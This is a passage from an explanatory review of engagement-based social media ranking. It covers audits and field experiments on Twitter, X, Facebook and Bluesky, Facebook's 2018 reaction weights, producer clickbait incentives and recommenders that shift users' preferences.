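The experiments used only artificial data generated from the researchers' own model. Ranking by estimated utility achieved the highest utility possible in the simulation. Ranking by the sum of moreishness and utility, which stood in for engagement, did much worse when the two conflicted. The method could not separate the effects of moreishness and utility when both faded at the same rate. The test of decay rates used about a million sessions from one simulated user, which would take a real person 280 years at ten visits a day. Agarwal and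 colleagues suggest pooling data from people who behave alike, but that assumes the company can tell whose preferences are similar before it has estimated them.

### Is the reflective self the right judge?

Both models treat the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants. Kleinberg and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and their results depend on it. Once the reflective self has had enough, every further item counts as a loss, however much the user enjoys it.

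The loss is smaller if that enjoyment counts toward the reader's utility. Suppose each item in the second phase gives 0.5 points of pleasure. At p = 0.8, the reader in the first example then gets a utility of 2 instead of 0. If the pleasure is worth 1 point, as much as the time it takes, longer sessions don't lower the reader's utility. So whether extra engagement harms the reader depends partly on how much unplanned pleasure is worth, which can't be inferred from session lengths or return visits.

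There are good reasons to give the reflective self more authority. It compares the whole session with other ways to spend the time, while the impulsive self considers only the next item. The reflective self also decides to install a time limit or delete an account. But people's plans can express ideals they would not enjoy living up to. A reader may intend to follow pension reform and still be right, at the end of a hard day, to prefer an hour of comedy. Field studies that ask people what they want from a feed face the same problem.

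The model may also overestimate utility, because its reflective self accurately forecasts how much each visit will be worth. Utility never falls below zero because users who expect a loss stay away. Someone who always intends to read two stories, and forgets how the last visit went, would open the app at p = 0.9 and lose 5 points each time. A link from a friend can have the same effect, since it brings people into the app before they have decided whether to go.

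### Can returning be a habit?

*System-2 Recommenders* also assumes that lasting effects on visits come from utility, but habit can produce them too. A reader may open a news app every morning over coffee whether or not yesterday's stories were any good. If these visits have nothing to do with what the app showed, the base rate in the formula can account for them. But if moreish sessions slowly built up the habit, their effect on visits fades slowly, and the method will count it as utility.

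Agarwal and colleagues leave long-term addiction out of their model and acknowledge that people may keep returning to a service that does not meet their goals. But they cite earlier research that found a positive correlation between utility and long-term retention, and argue that return visits should therefore reflect utility on average, and do so better than engagement. This is a reasonable argument for using return visits as evidence, but a weaker one for optimising them, because the correlation may weaken once return visits become a target, as Goodhart's law predicts. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that a platform could raise its number of daily users by making each session so engaging that impulse brings people back.

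*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022), which models how rest affects long-run use, also assumes that more relevant content brings more frequent visits. In its model, people's interest declines as they consume more, and they gradually leave if recommendations are regularly poor. The assumption would fail for people with a strong habit, who could keep visiting long after the recommendations had stopped being useful.

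Return visits can also understate value. Someone who finds a flat on a rental site has no reason to come back the next day, while someone still searching may visit every morning. A system trained only on the timing of visits would score the successful search lower than the unfinished one.

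## Do people want what engagement-based ranking shows them?

The two-selves model explains how a feed could gain engagement while its readers get less out of it, but not how often this happens on real platforms. Researchers have looked for evidence by asking people about the posts in their feeds, and by changing the feeds and measuring the effects. Engagement-based ranking relies on what economists call revealed preferences, which are inferred from people's choices. Stated preferences are what people say they want.

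Most of these studies compare engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first, and makes no predictions. A chronological feed reflects one deliberate choice, whom to follow, though few people would call it ideal.

### What Twitter users said about their timelines

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Americans who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten posts from each person's ranked timeline, covering the page so that nobody could read ahead. At the same moment, the researchers fetched the ten newest posts from the accounts the person followed. Participants then answered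 questions about all the posts in random order, including whether they wanted to see posts like this one when they used Twitter (yes, no or indifferent).

People valued the ranked posts slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (SD). If yes, indifferent and no are scored as 1, 0 and −1, the SD can't be larger than 1, so the difference is equivalent to at most 6 posts in every 100 moving up one step, for example from indifferent to yes. For political posts, people valued the ranked ones less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 SD, equivalent to at most 18 posts in every 100 moving down one step.

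Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked timeline, so by that measure they preferred it. But when asked about the posts, people thought those in the ranked timeline were only slightly better overall, and they thought its political posts were worse. The slight improvement probably came from posts about other subjects.

The political posts that the ranking favoured were also much angrier. The table shows how the ranked timeline differed from the chronological one, according to the participants.

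| Outcome | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political posts | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all posts | +0.27 |
| Anger felt by the reader, political posts | +0.37 |
| Happiness felt by the reader, all posts | +0.12 |
| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
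| Reader's opinion of their opponents after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side after reading | +0.08 |

Readers of the ranked timeline felt happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had predicted that they would feel happier and less angry, because companies test their feeds for retention and people should return to something pleasant. Using a language model to rate the posts' anger, political leaning and hostility gave broadly similar results, so the differences don't depend on how participants read each post.

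The audit did not test whether people valued the political posts less because those posts were angrier. That explanation fits the data, but people may have disliked the posts for another reason, such as the quality of the argument.

The audit recorded each timeline at a single moment, and participants answered questions about posts one at a time, including some they might have scrolled past. It can't show how satisfied people were with a whole session or a year of using Twitter. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than the Twitter users in a large national survey. The algorithm had some influence on the chronological timeline too, because people often follow accounts that the ranked timeline has shown them. Over a longer period, ranking can also change what people post.

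### Ranking by people's answers

If engagement is a poor guide to what people want, a feed could rank posts by people's answers instead. Milli and colleagues simulated such a feed by sorting each participant's roughly 20 posts by that person's answers and keeping the top ten, with ties broken at random. Someone who answered yes to 7 posts, indifferent to 8 and no to 5 would see all 7 "yes" posts and a random 3 of the 8 "indifferent" ones.

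This stated-preference timeline was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's ranking, and its posts made readers happier. But ranking by people's answers may also make a feed more one-sided. The timeline was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer posts from the reader's political opponents. It was less hostile mainly because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's. Readers' opinions of the two sides did not differ significantly between the two timelines.

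Changing how the feed breaks ties could avoid some of this. Ties are common because there are only three possible answers, and the researchers tried breaking them in favor of posts that were not hostile to the reader's opponents. In the example, the last 3 posts would come from the less hostile of the 8 that the reader was indifferent to. This greatly reduced hostility without making the feed more one-sided than either of the real timelines. However, the designer, not the reader, then decides that hostility is bad, though only among posts the reader has no opinion about.

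The simulation had few posts to choose from, and engagement-based ranking had selected about half of them. Polite posts from the other side may have been too rare to be included, even if readers would have welcomed them. The simulated timeline was built from posts people said they wanted, but nobody used it, so it can't show whether they would have enjoyed using it or come back the next day.

In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) were more hopeful about deliberate choice. They argue that snap decisions are more prejudiced than considered ones, so an algorithm that learns from quick behaviour picks up biases its users would not endorse. They tested this in the United States and India by comparing Facebook's News Feed, which learns mostly from quick reactions to friends' posts, with its "People You May Know" algorithm, which learns from more carefully considered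 friend requests. The News Feed favoured posts by friends of the user's own race or religion, but the researchers detected no such bias in the friend suggestions.

One algorithm ranks posts and the other ranks people, so they differ in more than the speed of the choices they learn from. Still, the comparison suggests that slower choices can give a fairer picture of what someone wants. In the Twitter audit, however, people's considered answers favoured their own political side more than their engagement did. People may be uncomfortable about preferring their own race but willing to say that they would rather not hear from the other party.

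### When a reply is an objection

Replies are an especially ambiguous form of engagement because people reply both to posts they enjoy and to posts they can't stand. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examines how this ambiguity affects the "For You" feed on X. The researchers recruited 715 active American users in September and October 2024 and collected their ranked and chronological feeds. Participants filled in a standard questionnaire about 19 values, such as tradition, security and caring for others, and an AI model judged which of these values each post expressed.

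*Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) reports that posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values, but the posts the algorithm was more likely to promote tended to conflict with them. To find out why, the researchers recorded which posts participants liked, reposted and replied to over 24 hours. People generally liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but the posts they replied to matched less well. Democrats' replies went, on average, to posts that slightly conflicted with their values.

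*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (Gault, 2026) reports that replies made up only 6.8% of interactions. Likes and reposts were far more common and generally matched people's values. This is hard to reconcile with Stanford's own summary, *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), which states that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The researchers' explanation is that X gives replies much more weight.

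A rough calculation shows how replies could strongly affect ranking even though they are rare. Out of 100 interactions, about 7 are replies and 93 are likes or reposts. With the weights Twitter published in 2023 (13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like), the replies contribute about 95 points, and the other 93 interactions contribute about 47 if all are counted as likes. With the August 2026 weights, the replies contribute only 35. The weights in use in autumn 2024 may have differed from both sets. X also applies the weights to predicted probabilities, so the calculation holds only if its predictions have similar proportions. If they do, someone who likes a dozen posts they agree with and argues with one they hate could be shown more posts like the one they hate.

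Epstein and colleagues propose that this creates a feedback loop, in which people argue with a post, get more like it and argue again. But their study was observational, and they did not change anyone's replies or the weight X gave them. Another possibility is that the feed promotes whatever is popular across the site. Posts with high engagement across X tended to match Republican values, so promoting them would show Democrats more posts they disagree with even if they never replied to anything. In an article for Fast Company Middle East, the researchers reported that the mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats, which either explanation could account for.

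X may also have changed since then. IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said the company now recommends about a tenth as much content that provokes anger. The lower reply weight in the August release is consistent with his statement, but neither measures what people now see.

A post can also conflict with someone's values without leaving them dissatisfied. A person who cares about tradition may want to know what its critics are arguing, and may enjoy answering them. The participants described their values in general and did not rate the posts, so this study is weaker evidence about satisfaction than the Twitter audit, which asked about each post.

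### What happens when researchers change the feed

Experiments that assign people to feeds at random can get past some of these difficulties. Five large field experiments have changed what people saw:

- Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, moved Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed during the 2020 US election, in cooperation with Meta, which owns both platforms.
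- George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and three colleagues hid rude or hostile posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube in the summer of 2022, as one of them describes in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center.
- Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, paid X users in 2023 to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks.
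- William Brady and colleagues built three feeds for Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders do this, and tested them around the 2024 US election. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes the trial.
- Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five rankings meant to reduce political hostility on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025.

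| Change to the feed | Users and duration | Engagement | Users' experience | Political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram: ranked to chronological | About 23,000 and 21,000; three months | Time spent fell substantially | Not a main outcome | No detectable change |
| Facebook, Twitter and YouTube: toxic posts hidden | 742; six weeks | Fell by 0.054 SD | Studied in a separate survey, with mixed results | Not a main outcome |
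| X: chronological to ranked | 1,206; seven weeks | Rose by 0.14 SD | No significant change in well-being | More conservative on several issues |
| X: ranked to chronological | 3,759; seven weeks | Fell by 0.06 SD (not significant) | No significant change in well-being | No significant change |
| Bluesky: three feeds compared | 2,000; eight weeks | No significant effect of the engagement-based feed on posting, liking or sharing | After the election, higher enjoyment with the feed that limited extreme users than with the engagement-based one | Engagement-based feed made people think others were more hostile to the other party |
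| Facebook, Reddit and X: five rankings meant to reduce hostility | 9,386; six months | Fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, rose by 19 on X | Slightly fewer positive experiences | Hostility between parties fell by 0.03 SD |

People used Facebook, Instagram and X more with the ranked feed than with the chronological one, although the difference was not significant for X users who switched the ranking off. By itself, this is weak evidence about satisfaction, because people may leave a chronological feed sooner out of boredom or because they find it easier to stop.

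The chronological feed also changed the mix of content people saw. On both Facebook and Instagram, it showed them more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, although on Facebook it also showed them less uncivil content (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, summary page, 2023). Someone who disliked the chronological feed might have disliked the extra politics rather than the lack of personalisation.

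Gauthier and colleagues measured well-being by asking about life satisfaction in general. A feed can annoy someone every morning without changing how they feel about their life, so the lack of an effect is weak evidence that people were equally happy with both feeds. They also found that turning the ranking on led people to follow more accounts run by conservative activists, while people who turned it off kept following the same accounts as before. After years of ranking, a chronological feed still contains many of the ranking's earlier suggestions, so the other studies, which switched people to one for a few weeks, probably understate how much the ranking has changed what people see.

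An experiment that hid toxic posts separates engagement from welfare more clearly. A browser extension hid posts and comments that it estimated at least two in ten people would find rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. Time on Facebook fell by about 9%, and people saw and clicked fewer advertisements. They spent some of that time on other platforms instead, such as Reddit.

Hiding those posts would look like a mistake on a company's dashboard. To learn whether users were worse off, the researchers ran a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments. The researchers then asked participants how much money they would want for a later task that involved reading similar posts. Someone who finds such posts unpleasant should ask for more. The answers were mixed, but some toxic posts lowered people's welfare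 by this measure. People can therefore be curious about a post and still want compensation for reading more like it. But the survey doesn't establish that hiding toxic posts made users in the field experiment better off on average, since reading posts for pay is different from scrolling through one's own feed.

In a trial on Bluesky, Brady's team compared a chronological feed, an engagement-based feed modelled on those of the large platforms, and a feed designed to limit the influence of a small number of extreme users. Moral outrage and political content were about 37% more common in the engagement-based feed than in the chronological one before the election, and nearly 80% more common after it. Yet people assigned to the engagement-based feed did not post, like or share significantly more than the others. After the election, people with the third feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than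 people with the engagement-based feed did.

This is the best evidence in the group that a feed can be both less provocative and more enjoyable, but the advantage in enjoyment appeared only after the election. Bluesky's users also lean left, and the researchers' engagement-based feed lacked the data and years of tuning behind a commercial one, which might have been both more engaging and more enjoyable. It is also unclear which feature of the third feed people liked. According to Northwestern University, it demoted toxic posts as well as prolific posters, while Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) describes it as limiting extreme users without judging content.

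Stray and colleagues ran the longest of these trials, testing rankings meant to reduce hostility. The rankings promoted or added posts with qualities such as compassion, reasoning or appeal to both parties, and one also demoted insults and outrage. People became slightly less hostile to the other party. The gap between how warmly they felt towards their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. But they also reported slightly fewer positive experiences on social media, and they spent a little more time on X.

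So people don't necessarily enjoy a feed more because it contains more of what researchers consider good for them. But the result doesn't show that they preferred the original ranking. The main analysis averaged five quite different changes across three platforms, so a ranking that people liked could be hidden among others that they didn't. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, and participants who used the platforms on their phones still saw the ordinary feed there.

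### How much use do people regret?

In *Digital Addiction*, the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) estimated how much of their time on social media people would rather have spent elsewhere, which none of the experiments above measured. In an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users, they paid some to use social media less for a few weeks and gave some a tool to limit their own future screen time.

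The payments reduced use even after they ended, which suggests that social media use is habit-forming. The limits also reduced use substantially, although people set them voluntarily and weren't paid to keep to them. Someone who always spends as long as they intend to doesn't need limits, so this reduction is evidence that people expected to use their phones more than they wanted to. The researchers fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

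The same estimate implies that more than two thirds of the time would remain if people had perfect self-control. This is evidence against treating every minute as a sign of satisfaction, and against treating most minutes as compulsion. Like the two-selves model, the estimate treats the plans people make in advance as their true preferences. It also doesn't show how much of the 31% is due to ranking, because notifications, messages from friends and boredom can draw people in as well.

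In a British poll, YouGov's *Most Britons have a negative view of social media companies*, 46% of users wanted to spend less time on social media, compared with 67% of those who used it for three hours or more a day. The heaviest users were more likely to want to cut down than users overall, which suggests that time spent is not a good measure of satisfaction.

### The case for trusting behaviour

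A defender of engagement-based ranking could reply that surveys are no more reliable than clicks. Saying that you would like to use your phone less requires no sacrifice, whereas spending an hour on an app means giving up something else you could have done. People may also give answers that reflect well on them. Someone who enjoys celebrity gossip every evening may still say they don't want such posts, because the question seems to be about what they approve of. The Twitter audit asked each person about some 20 posts in a row, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge that tiredness may have affected the answers, although they excluded people who failed attention checks.

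Even if we accept the answers, they are weak evidence against engagement-based ranking as a whole. In the Twitter audit, people slightly preferred the ranked posts overall, and their complaint was about the political ones. A company could reasonably conclude that it should rank political posts differently and leave the rest alone.

The feed people use is limited evidence of which one they prefer. When Gauthier and colleagues recruited participants in 2023, X let users pick a ranked or chronological feed, and 76% of participants were on the ranked one. That feed was the default, so many of them may never have thought about the choice. The 24% on the chronological feed had chosen it deliberately, and they used X slightly more often than the others.

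In September 2026, YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reported a poll in which Americans preferred chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%. Among the heaviest users of social media, however, 44% preferred algorithmic feeds and 38% chronological ones. These users have the most experience of algorithmic feeds, so their preference is hard to dismiss as ignorance.

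There are at least two ways to explain the difference. People who like what an algorithm picks for them may spend more time on social media, which would make the heaviest users the most satisfied. Or heavy use may make people accustomed to algorithmic feeds, so that a chronological one seems dull. The British poll makes the first explanation look incomplete, since so many heavy users there wanted to cut down, but the two polls covered different countries. Someone can also prefer an algorithmic feed while using an app and still wish they used it less.

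The split matters for measurement because a metric such as total time spent gives one person who scrolls for four hours a day the same weight as eight people who scroll for half an hour each. A company that optimises total time will tend to build the feed that its heaviest users prefer, even if most users would choose another. The poll also offered only two kinds of feed, so people who prefer an algorithm to a chronological list may be choosing personalisation rather than the mix of clicks, replies and viewing time that the algorithm is trained to predict.

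## What happens when producers and users adapt to the metric?

An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand people leaves the rest of the platform as it was. Publishers keep writing for the old ranking, and the system keeps learning from everyone else's clicks. When a company changes the ranking for all its users, the data it collects, the posts people write and what readers like can change in response. A metric that tracked satisfaction fairly well before the change may no longer do so.

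### How exposure becomes evidence

A recommender gets feedback only on the items it has shown. Suppose the news app has two equally good stories, and each is tapped by 10% of the readers who see it. By chance, story A gets 600 of the first 1,000 impressions. The app then ranks the stories by total taps and gives the top one 80% of the impressions in the next round.

| Round | Impressions (A, B) | New taps (A, B) | Total taps (A, B) |
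|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600, 400 | 60, 40 | 60, 40 |
| 2 | 800, 200 | 80, 20 | 140, 60 |
| 3 | 800, 200 | 80, 20 | 220, 80 |

After three rounds, A has nearly three times as many taps as B, although readers like them equally. Dividing taps by impressions would fix this case, since both stories have a click-through rate of 10%. But a rate is reliable only after enough impressions. If the app shows each new story to ten readers and drops any that nobody taps, it will drop about 35% of stories as good as these. A dropped story can't get taps, so its rate stays at zero and the mistake is never corrected. By contrast, an overrated story stays in the feed, so its rate soon falls to the right level.

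*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated this loop with 100 artificial users. At every step, each user chose one item based on their own tastes and the items' places in the list, while new items kept arriving. The study compared four common kinds of recommender with a random one and an ideal one that knew every user's true tastes. It measured how alike two users' behaviour was by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one of them had chosen.

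With recommenders trained only once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike and then drifted back. When retrained at every step on all the data so far, every recommender except the random one made similar users' choices more alike than the ideal one did, without a matching gain in utility. The users who got the least utility tended to be those whose choices had converged most. In a preliminary test, reweighting the training data to account for the recommender's influence raised utility and reduced the convergence.

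The simulated users already knew, on average, 98% of an item's value to them before choosing it. A recommender could therefore add little to what they knew, and influenced them mostly by moving items up or down the list. Real users know much less about the available items, so the simulation probably understates how much a recommender can help them.

Evidence from real platforms covers parts of the loop. In the seven-week experiment on X, people who turned off the ranking kept following the accounts it had suggested. *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) cites an analysis of data on about 208 million American Facebook users, which found that the site's ranking increased the separation between conservative and liberal audiences. That is a kind of convergence within groups, but a single round of personalisation could have caused it. The analysis doesn't show that retraining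 made the separation worse, or that people got less out of what they read.

### Choosing weights when producers respond

Producers can see which of their posts spread, and make more like them. A company that ranks posts by a weighted sum of predicted behaviours therefore has to consider how easily producers can inflate each one. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, distinguish three properties of a behaviour:

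- Value-faithfulness is how much more likely a person is to do it with an item they value than with one they don't. People click on good and bad items alike, but mostly "like" the good ones.
- Noise is the error in the system's prediction of the behaviour, which tends to be larger for rare behaviours.
- Strategy-robustness is how much it costs a producer to get more of the behaviour without improving the item.

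Their model has one user and two producers, one of whom has the better item. The user wants the better item to rank first. The best weight for each behaviour is then proportional to

value-faithfulness ÷ variance of the prediction

Suppose saving a story has a value-faithfulness of 3 but a variance of 9, because people rarely save anything, while both figures are 1 for tapping.

| Weights | Chance that the better story ranks first |
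|---|---|
| Saves only | 76% |
| Taps only | 76% |
| Saves count three times as much as taps | 78% |
| Taps count three times as much as saves | 84% |

A save reflects user satisfaction three times as faithfully as a tap, but it should get only a third of the weight. A company that shifts all the weight to the most faithful signal can make its ranking worse.

Each producer then decides how much effort to put into inflating each behaviour. Inflating a behaviour is equally hard for both, and both have the same amount to gain, so at equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing its own effort, they make the same effort and the effects cancel out. The better story is as likely to rank first as if neither had tried, and the user's best weights don't depend on how hard each behaviour is to inflate (its strategy-robustness). The producers still lose, because their effort doesn't improve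 their ranking. The weights that are best for them therefore favour behaviours that are hard to inflate.

This cancellation requires that raising the metric be equally hard for every producer and leave the item's value unchanged. If a tabloid can provoke replies more easily than a local paper can, weighting replies heavily would help the tabloid regardless of the value of its stories. A misleading headline also makes a story worse for the person who taps it. In either case, strategy-robustness matters to users too.

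Milli and colleagues tested their formula on links that people shared on Facebook in 2017. They assumed that a link was worth 1 point to a user who gave it a "love" reaction, and valued other reactions by how closely they correlated with "love". They used each month's data to set the weights for ranking the next month's links. Ranking with the formula yielded more of this value than ranking with Facebook's own weights, which counted every emoji reaction as five likes. It also promoted less misinformation and better-quality sites, although the formula used no data on either. But the researchers didn't ask users how much they valued the links, and they reranked old links, so publishers couldn't respond to the new weights.

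### When clickbait and quality rise together

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, let creators choose both how good to make an item and how many tricks to add, such as a sensational tone. Quality and tricks both raise engagement, but tricks cost creators less and annoy users. In one version of the model, a user with average patience gets

utility = quality − tricks + 1

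and refuses anything with a utility below zero. Engagement is quality plus tricks.

| Story | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and cheap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cheap clickbait | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Good and plain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Good with tricks | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Engagement-based ranking places the last story highest. Its creator would lose the reader by adding more tricks unless they also added quality. Among the stories that creators choose to make, those with more tricks therefore also have higher quality. Engagement still rewards quality in the sense that a good story with tricks outranks low-quality clickbait, but the reader gains nothing from either.

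Immorlica and colleagues proved that in this model, when users are all alike, the average quality of what people consume falls as tricks take more effort. If tricks take no effort, a creator with 1 unit of effort to spend can produce 1 unit of quality and 2 of tricks. If tricks take half as much effort as quality, the same creator can produce only a third of a unit of quality, because the rest of the effort goes on tricks. They also proved that when tricks take no effort, average quality equals what ranking directly by quality would achieve. They suggest that publishing the ranking formula may therefore improve quality, since creators would waste less effort working it out.

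However, readers are no better off in the case with the most quality, where tricks take no effort, because creators add tricks until readers' utility falls to zero. A feed that picked at random from acceptable stories would give creators no reason to add tricks or quality, so readers would get the plain story, with a utility of 1. In this model, engagement-based ranking is always worse than random choice when readers are alike and get some utility from even the plainest story.

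The results change when users differ in how well they tolerate tricks. Engagement-based ranking can then do better or worse than random choice. It can also produce less engagement than ranking by quality would, because creators who must each aim at a small group of users have less to gain from any one story and so invest less in it. A company that cares only about engagement could therefore do better by ranking on quality, if it could measure it.

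In the model, people can judge an item before they consume it. This assumption fits an angry tone, which is obvious from the first line, better than a headline that conceals an empty story. Immorlica and colleagues also looked for the predicted pattern in data from the Twitter audit, with the author's anger as the measure of tricks and the number of likes as the measure of quality. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 for the ranked timelines. Likes are a form of engagement, and anger may attract them, so the correlation is poor evidence that angry posts are better.

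### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook changed its News Feed ranking weights in 2018, and leaked documents later revealed much of what followed. Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, announced the change in *Bringing People Closer Together*. He said Facebook would rank posts higher if it predicted that people would want to discuss them with friends, and would favour posts from friends and family over those from publishers. It would also keep demoting "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting.

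Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more valuable. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report based on the internal documents, describes a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen during 2017, and the company feared that people might eventually leave.

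Facebook scored its progress in points for "meaningful social interactions". A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment earned 30, even if it was insulting. Multipliers then adjusted the points for whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

The change mostly worked by Facebook's own metrics. In tests in August 2018, time on the site fell as predicted, the decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved. But Facebook surveyed users repeatedly that summer, and many felt their feeds had gotten worse. Hagey and Horwitz give no figures for these surveys, so it is unclear how many people felt this way or how much the change was responsible. People did find posts from close friends more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, which was part of the original aim.

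Publishers and political parties noticed which posts the new weights favoured. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook that autumn about a post listing things white people are guilty of saying. It had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while the company's posts on self-care and animals struggled. His staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform". One Polish party's social media team told Facebook's researchers that the change had led it to shift from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

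These witnesses had a motive to blame the algorithm. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, and blaming Facebook gives political parties an excuse for attacking their opponents. The witnesses' accounts are more credible because Facebook's own data scientists reached a similar conclusion, writing of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. The report also includes a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages over 15 months, but this is weaker evidence because that period began with the Catalan independence crisis of 2017.

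Facebook also used its metric, meaningful social interactions, to judge proposals for correcting it. The company's ranking gave extra weight to posts likely to attract comments and shares as they passed along a chain of reshares. In spring 2020 the company reduced this weight for political and health posts, after early tests showed that this reduced false content. When staff proposed extending the change, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not accept a material loss of meaningful social interactions, according to a memo by the team's leader.

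Facebook disputed the newspaper's account. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), the company's vice president of global affairs, accused the whole series of deliberate mischaracterisation and of attributing false motives to Facebook's leaders. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find some ways to exploit any optimisation and that a team at Facebook worked to limit this.

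### The angry reaction

The weight of one emoji shows how long such a correction can take. The table shows how many likes two reactions were worth, as Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported from the same leak in the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*.

| Date | Angry | Love |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

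Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji takes more effort than tapping "like", so it indicates a stronger response. Staff warned early on that this could favour controversial posts. Zuckerberg once encouraged users to tap "angry" on things they disliked, though doing so would have led Facebook to show similar posts more often. In 2019 the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. After Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were as active as before.

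Reason (2021) objected that coverage of the leak ignored "love", which had the same extra weight and which people used about 25 times as often. The objection is right about the totals. People tapped "angry" 429 million times a week and "like" 63 billion times, so even with each angry reaction worth five likes, angry reactions would have added only about 3% to the points from likes. That may be why removing them reduced activity so little. But a small share of the total can still determine which posts reach the top if the angry reactions are concentrated on a few posts about politics and health.

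Producers also exploited the weight on comments. Until the 2020 revision, a comment containing only a full stop counted for as much as 15 likes, and people posted such comments to push posts up the feed.

### Did the change affect people's politics?

Germano and colleagues offer a reason why weighting shares and reactions heavily might favour extreme posts. In their model, people react to or share news close to their own opinion, and those with extreme opinions do so more readily. Extra weight on these actions therefore moves extreme items up the ranking, where more people click on them. Engagement rises, but the news people read becomes more polarised and less accurate.

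They then compared survey answers in Italy and the United States from before and after 2018. People who relied on the internet for political news, and especially on Facebook, became more hostile to the other side and more likely to report extreme positions, relative to people who didn't. This method accounts for existing differences between the groups, but not for other events that affected them differently. Both countries held national elections in 2018, and online news also included sources other than Facebook.

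The result conflicts with the 2020 experiment in which three months of a chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram left political attitudes unchanged. Germano and colleagues suggest that three months was too short, and that changing a few people's feeds misses effects that appear only when everyone's feed changes. Clementson (2026) similarly argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that people who post learn from the ranking what spreads, which changes what is available for anyone to read. If a party writes angrier posts because of the ranking, those posts also appear in chronological feeds, so an experiment comparing the two feeds would understate the ranking's total effect.

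### Changing what people like

A system can also raise its score by changing its users' tastes. Suppose a reader taps the app's best local story on 50% of visits and a sports story on 20%, but after ten visits of seeing only sport, they would tap sport on 90% of visits. Over 100 visits, local news would get 50 taps, while sport would get 83 (2 in the first ten visits and 81 in the rest). A system trained by reinforcement learning to maximise taps over all 100 visits would show this reader sport if earlier data revealed the pattern, whereas a myopic system, which maximises only the next tap, never would.

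This can happen without anyone intending it, and the reader may be glad of the new interest. In the earlier chess column example, exploration revealed a taste that some readers already had, while here the app creates one, but the taps could look the same in both cases.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to predict, before a company releases a new recommender, how it will change users' preferences. The researchers train a neural network on records of what people saw and chose to estimate each person's next preferences. Because preferences can't be observed directly, the network learns them from people's choices, using an assumed formula for how preferences lead to choices. The researchers then run the new recommender on simulated people. At each step, the network predicts a person's preferences,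 and the program draws a choice based on them and adds it to the history used for the next prediction.

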